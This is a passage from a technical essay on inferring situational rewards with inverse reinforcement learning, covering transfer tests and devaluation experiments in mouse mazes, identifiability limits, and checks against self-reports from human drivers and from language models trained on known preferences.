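where $r_0$ is the reward of a mouse that has just drunk and $r_1$ is the change for each hour. The model has two reward maps to learn, however many levels of thirst the experiment includes, and it can then compute a policy for a level that it has never seen.

Predicting the mice's behaviour in the old maze wouldn't show that the rewards are needed, because a copied policy can also depend on hours without water. Suppose that at some junction the move towards the water has no advantage at 0 hours and an advantage of 2 at 24 hours. The mice then make that move 50% of the time at 0 hours and 88% at 24 hours. If the advantage grows steadily with thirst, it is 1 at 12 hours, and the predicted rate is 73%. Simply averaging the two percentages gives 69%. It takes about 750 turns to tell these predictions apart at odds of 20 to 1, and even then a result favouring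 73% would support one way of interpolating over another without showing that the mouse plans.

Moving the walls at the same time makes the test much more demanding. The interpolated reward yields a new route, whereas the averaged policy cannot respond to the moved walls. But each of the two reward maps may contain arbitrary potentials from the fitting, which cancel in the old maze at every level of thirst but need not cancel in the new one. This applies to any rule that mixes rewards, including DIRL's drifting weights.

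It also matters whether the new context lies between the old ones. Predicting behaviour after 12 hours without water from data at 0 and 24 hours is interpolation. At 48 hours, the formula makes water twice as attractive as at 24, but a weak mouse might hardly move. The formula can't predict the effect of a different kind of motive, such as fear of a predator's scent, unless the description of the context includes that motive and the training data show its effect.

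### Testing when nobody knows the true reward

Nobody can calculate suboptimality for a real animal, so the modeller has to judge the rewards by whether they predict behaviour in the new environment:

1. Fit the rewards and the switching rule in the old maze, then freeze them.
2. Solve for each context's policy again, using the frozen reward and the new dynamics.
3. Score the new trips with context weights that depend only on the past.
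4. Score the old policy for each context on the same trips, copied node by node.
5. Refit the whole model on some of the new mice and score it on the others.

The copied policy's score shows how well the model can predict without the rewards, and the refit's score shows roughly how predictable the new behaviour is. If the copied policy scores −0.80, the frozen rewards −0.70 and the refit −0.60, the frozen rewards give half of the possible improvement over the copied policy. If the frozen rewards score below the copied policy, as they would in Villin and colleagues' single-environment case, they have failed as rewards, however well they predicted behaviour in the old maze.

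The comparison is uninformative if the copied policy and the refit score about the same, because then the new maze hasn't required the mice to do anything different. The modeller should therefore simulate candidate mazes beforehand and choose one where the competing rewards predict clearly different behaviour. For the thirsty mice, these should include a location-only reward and a reward that averages zero at each node, since the labyrinth data can't distinguish between them.

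With animals, it is hard to decide which trips to score. Step 2 assumes that the mouse knows the new dynamics, but a mouse learns about a moved wall by running into it, so even accurately inferred rewards will predict its first trips poorly. If the experimenter waits too long, the mouse may have settled into new routes that a simpler learning rule could explain equally well. A reasonable compromise is to start scoring once the mouse has encountered every change and stop after a set number of trips, with both limits chosen before the experiment.

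### The two groups of labyrinth mice

The closest thing to a transfer test in the labyrinth papers is that Zhu and colleagues found a "tired" context in both groups of mice. The other context was "thirsty" in mice without water in their cages and "exploring" in mice with water.

Fitting each group separately can produce a new reward that suits the new data. Finding two similar policies and giving them the same name is therefore much weaker evidence than predicting one group's behaviour with the other group's reward. As with DIRL, the definition of a trip also makes some kind of homing context more likely to appear.

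The switching rules did not carry over. In the thirsty group both contexts tended to persist, but in the other group the mice were more likely to switch from "exploring" to "tired" at the next step than to continue exploring. An average bout of "exploring" lasted less than two one-second steps. Something that brief is hard to interpret as a motive, even though the model gave "exploring" the higher probability at the start of a trip.

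Using the thirsty group's "tired" reward to predict the behaviour of the mice with water, as suggested earlier, would also require refitting the other reward and the switching table on some of the mice with water before scoring the rest. If the result did nearly as well as a full refit, the two groups would share a way of going home. This would still only show a shared policy, because both groups ran in the same maze, where a mouse that values home and one that has learned the turns could take the same route. Distinguishing between them would require testing whether both groups can still find their way home after a wall is moved.

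## Explanations that need no separate rewards

A mouse that runs to the water and then back to its cage may have two motives that alternate. Or it may have one set of preferences covering the whole trip, a learned sequence of turns, or a single constant desire and changing information about how to satisfy it. Models of all four kinds can predict held-out trips and give similar results when refitted to resampled data. An experimenter therefore has to find situations where they make different predictions.

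### One reward over a larger state

Any model with $K$ rewards is also a model with one reward. We only need to count the context as part of the state, so that "at the junction and thirsty" and "at the junction and tired" are different states:

$$R\big((s,k),a\big) = r_k(s,a)$$

Saying that a demonstrator has several rewards and saying that it has one reward of this kind are two descriptions of the same model, so no behaviour can distinguish them. Behaviour can still reveal whether the demonstrator plans ahead for a change of context.

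Zhu and colleagues' HIQL and Sheng and colleagues' PRISM both assume that it does not. They calculate the worth of an action in context $k$ as

$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over the possible next states. The same $k$ appears on both sides, as if the context never ended. A demonstrator that plans with the single large reward would use

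$$Q_k(s,a) = r_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_j \Lambda_{kj}(s')\, \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')\Big],$$

where $\Lambda_{kj}(s')$ is the probability of passing from context $k$ to context $j$ on reaching $s'$. The value of home can then affect what a mouse does while it is still thirsty.

The difference should be visible just before a switch that the mouse can foresee. Suppose a maze has two water ports, A and B, each three steps from a junction. The exit is two steps from A and eight from B. A drink at either port ends the mouse's thirst, after which reaching the exit is worth 4. From the junction, the mouse reaches the exit in 5 steps through A or 11 through B. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing A is worth 4 × (0.59 − 0.31), or about 1.1, more than choosing B. A mouse that plans ahead therefore chooses A 75% of the time.

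HIQL would fit this preference well by giving A a higher "thirsty" reward. The experimenter then closes the exit, opens a new exit two steps from B and eight from A, and lets the mice learn where it is.

| Position of the exit | Choices of A, contexts solved separately | Choices of A, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Near A | 75% | 75% |
| Near B | 75% | 25% |

About six choices are enough to tell the two predictions apart at odds of 20 to 1. A mouse might also prefer the port near the exit because it feels safer there. To test this, the experimenter can make both ports deliver too little water to quench its thirst. Planning for the trip home then gives the mouse no reason to favour the exit side, but fear still does.

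If the preference moves with the exit, the mouse does not treat its motives as separate problems, although it may still have both. If the preference stays with A, the result is consistent with HIQL's assumption, but the mouse may just be acting from habit.

A larger state can also explain the behaviour without changing motives. The labyrinth's port gives nothing for 90 seconds after a drink, so a mouse with constant preferences has a good reason to leave once it has drunk. To test this explanation, experimenters could refill the port immediately on randomly chosen visits and signal the refill with a light that the mice have learned to recognise. A mouse that was leaving only because the port was empty should then stay and drink again, while one whose motive has switched to going home should leave whether or not the light is on.

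### Habits and fixed strategies

Some models reproduce changing behaviour without any reward. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* (Nicoletti and Celani, 2026) uses finite-state controllers. A controller has a small number of internal states, each with fixed probabilities for the available actions. After each action and observation, it moves to another internal state, with fixed probabilities that depend on that action and observation.

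They fitted controllers to mice choosing between two ports, one of which gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%. The ports had a 2% chance of swapping roles after each trial. They used 126 sequences of trials for fitting and 33 for validation. A controller with four internal states accurately reproduced how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they changed sides after a swap. Two of its states strongly favoured left or right. The other two became active when expected rewards failed to arrive, and allowed the controller to try the other side.

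Zhu and colleagues used three reward functions for a similar task, in which the correct spout always gave a reward. The "exploration" reward mostly amounts to the rule of switching spouts on every trial. A reward function can reproduce that rule by giving a high score to the other spout, but this adds nothing to the rule's predictions.

The controller is also smaller. It has 55 free probabilities with four internal states, two actions and two outcomes, while HIQL has about 200 with three contexts and a history of three trials. The two studies used different mice and slightly different tasks, so this comparison doesn't show that controllers predict better. A simple test would be to fit both models to the same sessions and score them on held-out mice.

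*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* derives its reward from motif weights that are already fitted, so the reward also adds nothing to the predictions. Their accuracy therefore can't be evidence for the reward.

Even a crude strategy can resemble a goal. *Egocentrically-stable discriminative stimulus-based spatial navigation in mice* reports that untrained mice reached goals at the sides of a maze 43.7% of the time and goals in the middle only 18.6% of the time. This comparison used only three mice, but another version of the task with five mice gave similar figures, 45.7% and 20.7%. The side goals required two turns in the same direction, and the paper attributes the difference to mice that tended to repeat their turns. IRL could easily assign a reward to the sides of such a maze. Starting the mice from a different entrance would distinguish the two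 explanations, because mice with a turning bias would end up somewhere new, whereas mice that preferred a particular place would still go there.

Mice can also stick with a strategy once they find one that works. *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance* followed 14 mice through a series of mazes with several correct routes and movable barriers. Different mice settled on different solutions to the detours and kept using them. A model could represent each mouse's route as an individual preference for certain corridors, although the mouse may only be repeating what worked.

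### Making the outcome worthless

The standard test for habits in animal psychology is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made one kind repellent by pairing it with an injection that caused nausea. When the lever returned, it no longer delivered pellets, so the rats could not learn anything new from pressing it. Rats that had come to dislike the lever's pellets pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free ones. The first group must have known which pellets the lever had delivered and stopped wanting them. A rat acting purely from habit would have kept pressing, and Adams found in a later study that rats trained for much longer did.

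For a maze, the experimenter could give two ports differently flavoured water and pair one flavour with illness outside the maze. Thirsty mice would then run the maze with both ports dry. From the first junction, a goal-directed mouse should avoid the port that had supplied that flavour, while a mouse with a fixed route should still go there. Letting the mice drink their fill beforehand is a weaker test because it also changes the context. A mouse with one set of habits for thirst and another for fatigue would change its route even without a goal.

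The modeller must also decide in advance what devaluation does to the fitted reward. In the two-room maze from the section on new environments, the mouse turned left towards room A 71% of the time. If the fitted reward is 1 for being in room A, making that room worthless sets the reward to 0, and the mouse should turn left half the time. If the fitted reward is 0.9 for turning left, devaluing room A doesn't change it, and the prediction stays at 71%. A reward for turning left therefore predicts the same behaviour as a habit in this test. It takes about 30 turns to distinguish the two predictions at odds of 20 to 1. Mice may quickly notice that the ports are dry, so pooling the first few turns of many mice is better than recording 30 from one.

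Rosenberg and colleagues found that mice in the labyrinth were making the correct series of turns to the port after only about ten rewards, and that many improved suddenly. This argues against slowly built habits early in the night. But a mouse could collect up to 280 drops in seven hours, so a habit could form later through repetition. Testing one group after an hour and another after six would show whether a route that began as goal-directed had become a habit.

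### Changes in belief, noise and foresight

A demonstrator can change its behaviour while its reward stays the same. Steinhardt and Evans give several examples in an essay on IRL models with mistaken assumptions. In one, a person walks to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer some other reason for the trip, such as a liking for walks.

The two-spout task has the same difficulty. A mouse that always wants water may stay with a spout while it believes that spout will give water, waver after getting none, and then move to the other. This could look like three intentions. Zhu and colleagues included as a baseline a learning model that estimates the value of each spout from past outcomes and lets old estimates fade. They report that HIQL did substantially better with several intentions than with one, but a more direct test would be to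 always mark the rewarded spout with a light. Changes of belief should then no longer produce "exploration", while a mouse with a real urge to explore should still try the unlit spout occasionally.

Noise is easier to check for in existing data. Suppose one action is worth 3 more than another, so an attentive mouse chooses it 95% of the time. If the mouse becomes careless and differences in worth affect its choices only a third as much, it chooses that action 73% of the time. A researcher using a switching model would infer a strong motive and a weak one. However, carelessness should shrink the log odds of every choice by the same factor, while a new motive should strengthen some preferences and weaken or reverse others. General carelessness does not fit Zhu and colleagues' "disengaged" context, because the mice chose at random only after errors.

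A change in planning depth can reverse a preference. Suppose one port gives one drop two steps away and another gives three drops eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ports are worth 0.81 and 1.29, so the mouse favours the far one. At 0.7, they are worth 0.49 and 0.17, so it favours the near one. If the model fixes the discount factor, a fall in the mouse's foresight looks like a new liking for the near port. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can move both ports to the same distance. A short-sighted mouse will then choose three drops over one, but a mouse that likes the one-drop port itself may still choose it.

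Steinhardt and Evans show that a wrong assumption about planning can badly distort an inferred reward. They simulated inference about Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she planned rationally, apart from random noise, assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which immediate costs weigh especially heavily, never assigned this a high probability. A switching model could divide the nine days into a long "relax" context and a short "work" context, even though Alice's goal never changed.

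Skalse and Abate prove exactly when a reward can be inferred correctly, up to equivalence, despite a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator plans. For every possible reward, the demonstrator must behave as the assumed planner would under some equivalent reward. If rewards count as equivalent when they rank policies in the same order, a wrong noise level meets this condition, because making choices noisier has the same effect as scaling the reward down. A wrong discount factor generally does not meet it. Therefore, if a switching model infers proportional rewards in two contexts (after allowing for potential shaping), the demonstrator may have the same motive in both and choose more carelessly in one. The motive could equally be weaker in one context, as when an animal is less thirsty, and these choices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

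### Observations missing from the record

The demonstrator may also know something that the modeller doesn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure and nobody recorded it, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time. A model with two contexts could assign the doctors two goals, when they have one goal and use blood pressure readings that are missing from the data.

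Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted nearly optimally and ask how much missing information this would require. Their model gives each trajectory $n$ the reward

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_{j} \kappa(x,\mu_j)\, z_{n,j,a}$$

Here $x$ is what the record contains and $\bar r$ is a reward shared by all trajectories. The factor $\kappa(x,\mu_j)$ is large when $x$ is close to a reference point $\mu_j$, so each number $z_{n,j,a}$ raises or lowers the reward for one action in one region. The method first fits the shared reward with every $z$ at zero. It then freezes that reward and searches for small additions that make the remaining actions appear optimal. It measures missing information by the average total size of these additions per trajectory.

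In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the expert went left or right at a central point. The shared reward matched 67.9% of the actions there, and the additions raised this to 99.6%. The additions had an average size of 1.2 in this task, 1.1 when one hidden variable controlled two forks, and 2.7 when two independent variables controlled them. Their size therefore increased with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of places where it affected the expert's choice.

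Benac and colleagues also hid parts of the record in a cancer treatment simulator and in intensive care data on low blood pressure. Each percentage below is the share of expert actions that the model matched.

| Information given to the model | Shared reward | With additions | Size of additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one tissue measure | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: two tissue measures and time | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
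| Cancer: time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: all recorded variables | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The sizes are more informative than the improved matches. For each intensive care stay, the method fits 120 numbers (30 reference points for each of four actions) to the same actions that it then matches, so a 90% match is not a prediction of unseen behaviour. Restoring the useful clinical variables reduced the size from 13.66 to 5.63, while adding weak predictors hardly changed it. Much of what looked like variation between doctors reflected variables that the researchers had hidden.

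The remaining 5.63 could come from unrecorded bedside information or from doctors with different priorities. The method cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because it represents missing information as a change in reward. It also assumes that the doctors share a goal, which favours the first explanation from the start.

A modeller could run the same comparison for situational rewards by fitting the labyrinth data with and without the port's readiness in the state, then checking whether the "home" context shrinks or disappears. If it does, the context was at least partly a proxy for readiness. Time since the last drink is harder to interpret, because the mouse can use it to judge whether the port is ready, and it also affects how thirsty the mouse is.

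### A hidden counter in the switching rule

A missing variable doesn't always create a false reward. In Sheng and colleagues' gridworld, the demonstrator really does have two rewards, "goal" and "abandon", and each barrier makes it 15 percentage points more likely to switch between them. The record omits the demonstrator's frustration counter, which counts barriers and resets to zero after each switch.

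A switching rule that responds to barriers but has no memory can't count them, so it gives every hit the same chance of causing a switch. If the demonstrator keeps hitting barriers, it switches after 2.9 hits on average, which makes that chance 34%. The true chance is 15% at the first barrier and 60% at the fourth, so the rule would predict too many early switches and too few late ones even if both rewards were correct. HIQL's rule is even cruder, because its switching probabilities don't respond to barriers at all.

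PRISM's recurrent network can follow the count of barriers, but it might partly learn to track the number of steps instead, because barriers accumulate as time passes. An experimenter could separate the two by giving some demonstrators many barriers in a short walk and others few barriers in a long one.

A single reward could also explain why the demonstrator gives up. If each barrier carries a larger penalty than the last, a planner might abandon the goal once the penalties on the remaining route become too large. It should also start avoiding barriers before it gives up, since it can foresee the rising penalties. The simulated demonstrator in the gridworld does not do this, because the counter affects only its switching and leaves its "goal" policy unchanged. In a real animal, a gradual shift towards barrier-free routes would therefore be evidence for planning with one reward.

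SWIRL's location-dependent switching similarly uses location in place of history. Ke and colleagues justify it partly by arguing that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again. Distance from the port is then a rough measure of the time since the last drink. Holding a mouse beside the closed port for different lengths of time after a drink would separate location from elapsed time. If the mouse's next goal depends on how long it waited, switching depends on elapsed time, which the location rule leaves out.

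### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Each of these experiments can rule out a particular explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some alternatives always remain. They describe a demonstrator as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. Any reward is compatible with any observed behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

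One might hope to reject such a planner for being contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair lets us reconstruct the behaviour with a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But they can build these three pairs from the behaviour with only a few more instructions:

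- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that copies the behaviour;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the lowest.

All three are therefore close to the simplest explanation, provided the programming language can express these basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner barely changes the complexity of any explanation. For example, the explanation that a mouse wants water and plans well is about as simple as the explanation that it hates water and plans against its own wants.

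They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the three pairs above. It has to specify where and by how much the person errs, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If they are right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answers. Observing behaviour in more environments removes much of the ambiguity from shaping, but not this problem, because the copying planner can include the behaviour in every environment.

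Steinhardt and Evans similarly conclude that a model with the wrong reward can predict behaviour better than one with the right reward. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal can do better, but small errors elsewhere may easily lower its accuracy by more than that 1%. The first model then scores higher, but it will predict that the person keeps doing boring work even when a shortcut to the goal becomes available.

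Nicoletti and Celani show that a model can predict an agent's behaviour well while using a different mechanism. They simulated an agent that added up the digits it saw and chose one action if the total was even and another if it was odd. A controller with three internal states reproduced the agent's behaviour exactly, although it tracked only whether the total was odd or even and not the total itself.

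Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a competent plan. They argue that people must already share some of these, since they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. For the mice, a modest version would be to assume that they use the same planner in every context and that it usually picks better actions over worse ones. This rules out the reversed planner. It also prevents the modeller from explaining behaviour in one context by a love of water and in the next by a hatred of home that the mice act against.

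Another response is to learn the planner from behaviour. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong planning models caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. A modeller could measure how noisy a mouse's choices are and how far ahead it plans in a simple task with different numbers of drops at different distances, then hold those values fixed in the maze. This still assumes that a thirsty mouse prefers more drops to fewer, which few people would dispute.

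Interventions reveal more than the theorem might suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the demonstrator's complete behaviour, so there is nothing left to predict. In an actual experiment, the modeller fits the copying planner before making the water unpleasant or moving the exit, so the planner makes a definite prediction that can be wrong. Someone can always add the new behaviour to the planner afterwards, but an explanation that needs a new entry after every experiment has no predictive value. The reversed pair, however, makes the same correct predictions as the original in every experiment, so only an assumption can exclude it.

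If we assume the mouse is a reasonably competent planner, I think these experiments can show that its route depends on what it gets at the end, and whether it prepares for a change of motive. They are weaker evidence of what the mouse values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available. A model in which Bob values smoking correctly predicts his choices across a wide range of altered circumstances, yet he may smoke only because he is addicted.

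## Asking the demonstrators and using other outside evidence

Unlike mice, human demonstrators can report the reasons for their behaviour. A driver, for example, can say whether they were late. These reports are evidence from outside the model fit, and they can support the name given to a context, which is otherwise based only on how the modeller interprets its policy. People are sometimes wrong about their own reasons, so a study has to test the reports as well as the model.

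The modeller can ask demonstrators which context was active, when it changed and what mattered in it. A driver can answer the first two questions while watching a recording of the trip. Those answers test the switching rule, and answers to the third question test the reward. A driver can rate how much it mattered to save time, save fuel or keep a safe distance, though nobody can state 508 separate rewards. If the fitted reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the modeller can compare its weights with those ratings. The ratings have no fixed unit, so the comparison should use correlations or rank order.

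### Collecting the reports

A study of drivers could use this protocol:

1. Collect every report before the driver sees any of the model's output.
2. Ask close to the moment. Questions during the drive are dangerous and may change it, so replay a recording the same day and pause at random times. Pausing only where the model changes context would hint that something happened there.
3. Let drivers describe what they were doing in their own words before offering labels such as "hurried". People who have not seen the model's output then sort the descriptions.
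4. Use some of the drives to decide which label goes with which context, and measure agreement on the others. As with matching contexts between fits, the best pairing will look good partly by chance.
5. Collect comparison reports from other people, both drivers of the same route and observers who watch the recording.

Choice-blindness experiments show why the first step matters. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Most people missed the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. A driver who is told "you were in a hurry here" might similarly give reasons for hurrying even if they had not been in a hurry.

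Labels can change behaviour too. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), twelve people demonstrated tasks to a robot. When an explanation named the feature the robot was unsure about, they overwhelmingly reported emphasising that feature, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. Without the explanation, they often misidentified which feature their demonstrations had left unclear. So a driver who learns the label "hurried" before a second drive may change both how they drive and what they report.

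The other drivers in step 5 control for the effects of the road. Drivers slow down near schools and speed up on motorways, so a stranger's reports about the same route may fit the model quite well. The observers control for what can be inferred from the car's movement alone, since they can see how it moved but don't know what the driver was thinking.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose the modeller compares a driver's reports with the model's most probable context at 100 moments:

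| | Model: hurried | Model: not hurried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: hurried | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Driver: not hurried | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree at 70 moments, so the raw agreement is 0.70. But two unrelated sets of labels with these totals would also agree often. Both would be "hurried" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and both "not hurried" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which makes 0.54 in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the labels achieve:

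$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.54}{1 - 0.54} \approx 0.35$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated labels. With these totals it couldn't exceed 0.78, because the driver reported "hurried" more often than the model assigned it.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare contexts. If the driver and the model each label 5 of the same 100 moments "hurried", but only 2 of those labels coincide, they agree on 94 moments, yet kappa is only 0.37.

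The table also shows that the model misses many of the driver's hurried moments, which kappa alone would not reveal. When the model's context is "hurried", the driver reports being hurried 83% of the time, compared with 70% for a moment picked at random. When it is "not hurried", the driver agrees only half the time.

If the 100 moments were independent, the standard error of kappa would be about 0.10, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.15 to 0.54. But a driver who is late usually stays late, so moments from the same drive are not independent, and it is safer to resample whole drives. Another check is to shift the driver's reports along the recording by a random amount, recalculate kappa, and repeat this many times. This keeps the lengths of the bouts and shows how much agreement arises when the timing is wrong.

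To test whether the model changes context at the right times, the modeller can count how many of the driver's reported changes fall near the model's. Suppose the model changes context six times in a 30-minute drive, and a reported change matches if it falls within ten seconds of one of those changes. The matching windows cover 120 of the 1,800 seconds, or about 7%. If the driver also reports six changes, an average of 0.4 would match by chance, and three or more would match by chance in about one drive in 200. A driver may feel late some time before the driving shows it, so the modeller should first use separate drives to estimate the usual delay.

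The observers' labels help to interpret kappa. If they agree with the model as well as the driver's do, the driver may only be inferring a motive from the recording, as the model does from the data. Moments where the driver and an observer disagree are the most informative. With only two possible labels, the model must match either the driver or the observer. If both were equally likely, it would match the driver at 26 or more of 40 such moments about 4% of the time. A result that high would suggest that the driver knows something the observer missed, and that it affected the driving.

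### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling more than we can know*, argued that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and mostly explain them by guessing. In one example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

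More recent evidence on stated preferences is much more favourable. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of the studies used hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size and traffic, and a third used real films. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from each person's choices and correlated them with the weights that person reported.

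The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. On average, 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes, and only three predicted 0.80 or more.

To check whether participants were merely inferring their weights from their own choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer, but not the participant, for accuracy. The participants' average correlations were still higher than the observers', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' correlations were about 0.63 and 0.32, so anyone who looks at the choices can achieve much of the accuracy for homes, while the results for films are better evidence of private knowledge.

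People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three simplifying rules they had used, where guessing would give about 17%. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and neither the traits that the researchers measured nor people's ratings of their own insight predicted it. A study of drivers therefore has to identify the reliable reporters with a task that has known answers, such as a series of simple choices between routes, rather than with a questionnaire.

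These findings are compatible with the stockings experiment. Shoppers had no reason to suspect that position influenced them, whereas the attributes of a home were on the screen and varied from choice to choice. For the same reason, a driver's report may be better evidence of what mattered in a context than of what triggered that context. The driver may know that time mattered more than fuel, but not that a slow lorry ten minutes earlier had made them impatient.

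There are two reasons to expect lower accuracy on the road than in these studies. The participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. The model of choosing a home also involves no planning, whereas IRL weights depend on assumptions about how far ahead the driver looks.

A student thesis on food choice reports a much worse result. Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. The attribute that mattered most in a person's choices matched the one they ranked first for only 12.9% of people, and picking attributes at random would give 11%. The result may partly reflect poor estimates of the weights, because 27 choices provide little information about nine weights. Requiring the top attributes to match is also a strict test when two attributes matter almost equally.

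The estimates can also be wrong because the model of how people choose is wrong, and then accurate reports will seem inaccurate. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants used the full weighted sum that studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed for everyone. They think this is one reason those studies underestimated how much people know.

### Language models with known preferences

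With people, both the report and the fitted weights may be wrong. Language models allow a cleaner test because researchers can train known preferences into them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on choices made by 100 fictional characters. For example, Macbeth might choose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, which never appeared in the training text. A character's weights applied only when the prompt named that character, so each model in effect had 100 situational rewards with labelled contexts.

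The researchers first estimated the weights from new choices, and these estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. They then asked the models for their weights directly, in separate conversations so that the models could not look back at their choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, without the extra training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people usually want cannot explain the trained models' reports.

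Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters left out of those examples. It also raised the correlations for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This is useful only if the examples come from known weights. If a modeller used rewards inferred by IRL as the correct answers, the training itself could make the reports agree with IRL, and the agreement would be circular.

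A language model can also behave correctly but report wrongly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and tested them at different points in training. The table shows the results for one model with 32 billion parameters.

| | Earlier in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Choices against intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
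| Reports against weights behind the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At the earlier point, a modeller who trusted the reports would have rejected rewards that were largely correct. The reports became accurate later, without any training on reporting. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, even though the choices were good.

Atkinson and colleagues also studied 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that did not. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports use some of the same parts of the model as the choices. If the method works outside this narrow setting, it could help a modeller decide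 whether to trust a report when the true weights are unknown.

A model can report its preferences accurately without monitoring its decisions as it makes them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model may instead retrieve a fact about its preferences that was stored during training. A stored fact is good enough for checking a fitted reward as long as it is still true, but later training could change the model's choices without updating the stored description.

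Observers can also help test a model's self-reports. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compares a model's report of its own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its text is) with the guess of a different model given the same prompt and sentence. The report counts as evidence of special access only if it is more accurate than the other model's guess. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for such access as mixed. In one experiment it covers, models' stated judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

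### Questionnaires and inferred rewards

Few IRL studies have compared inferred rewards with what people say about themselves. The main examples come from one research group in Seoul and use personality questionnaires, without asking people which context they were in. No study appears to have compared situational rewards with demonstrators' moment-by-moment reports.

In *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) had 47 students play a driving game in which they earned more points by going faster and lost points for crashing. They fitted one reward function to each driver and compared it with the driver's score on the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a standard questionnaire. More impulsive drivers had higher inferred rewards just before overtaking by changing lanes (correlation 0.46). They also had higher inferred rewards for driving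 at top speed close behind another car.

Some of these correlations may be due to chance. The researchers divided speed and distance into 121 combinations and found four where the reward correlated with impulsivity, at 0.35 to 0.39. With 47 people, about two of 121 measures unrelated to impulsivity would pass their threshold by chance.

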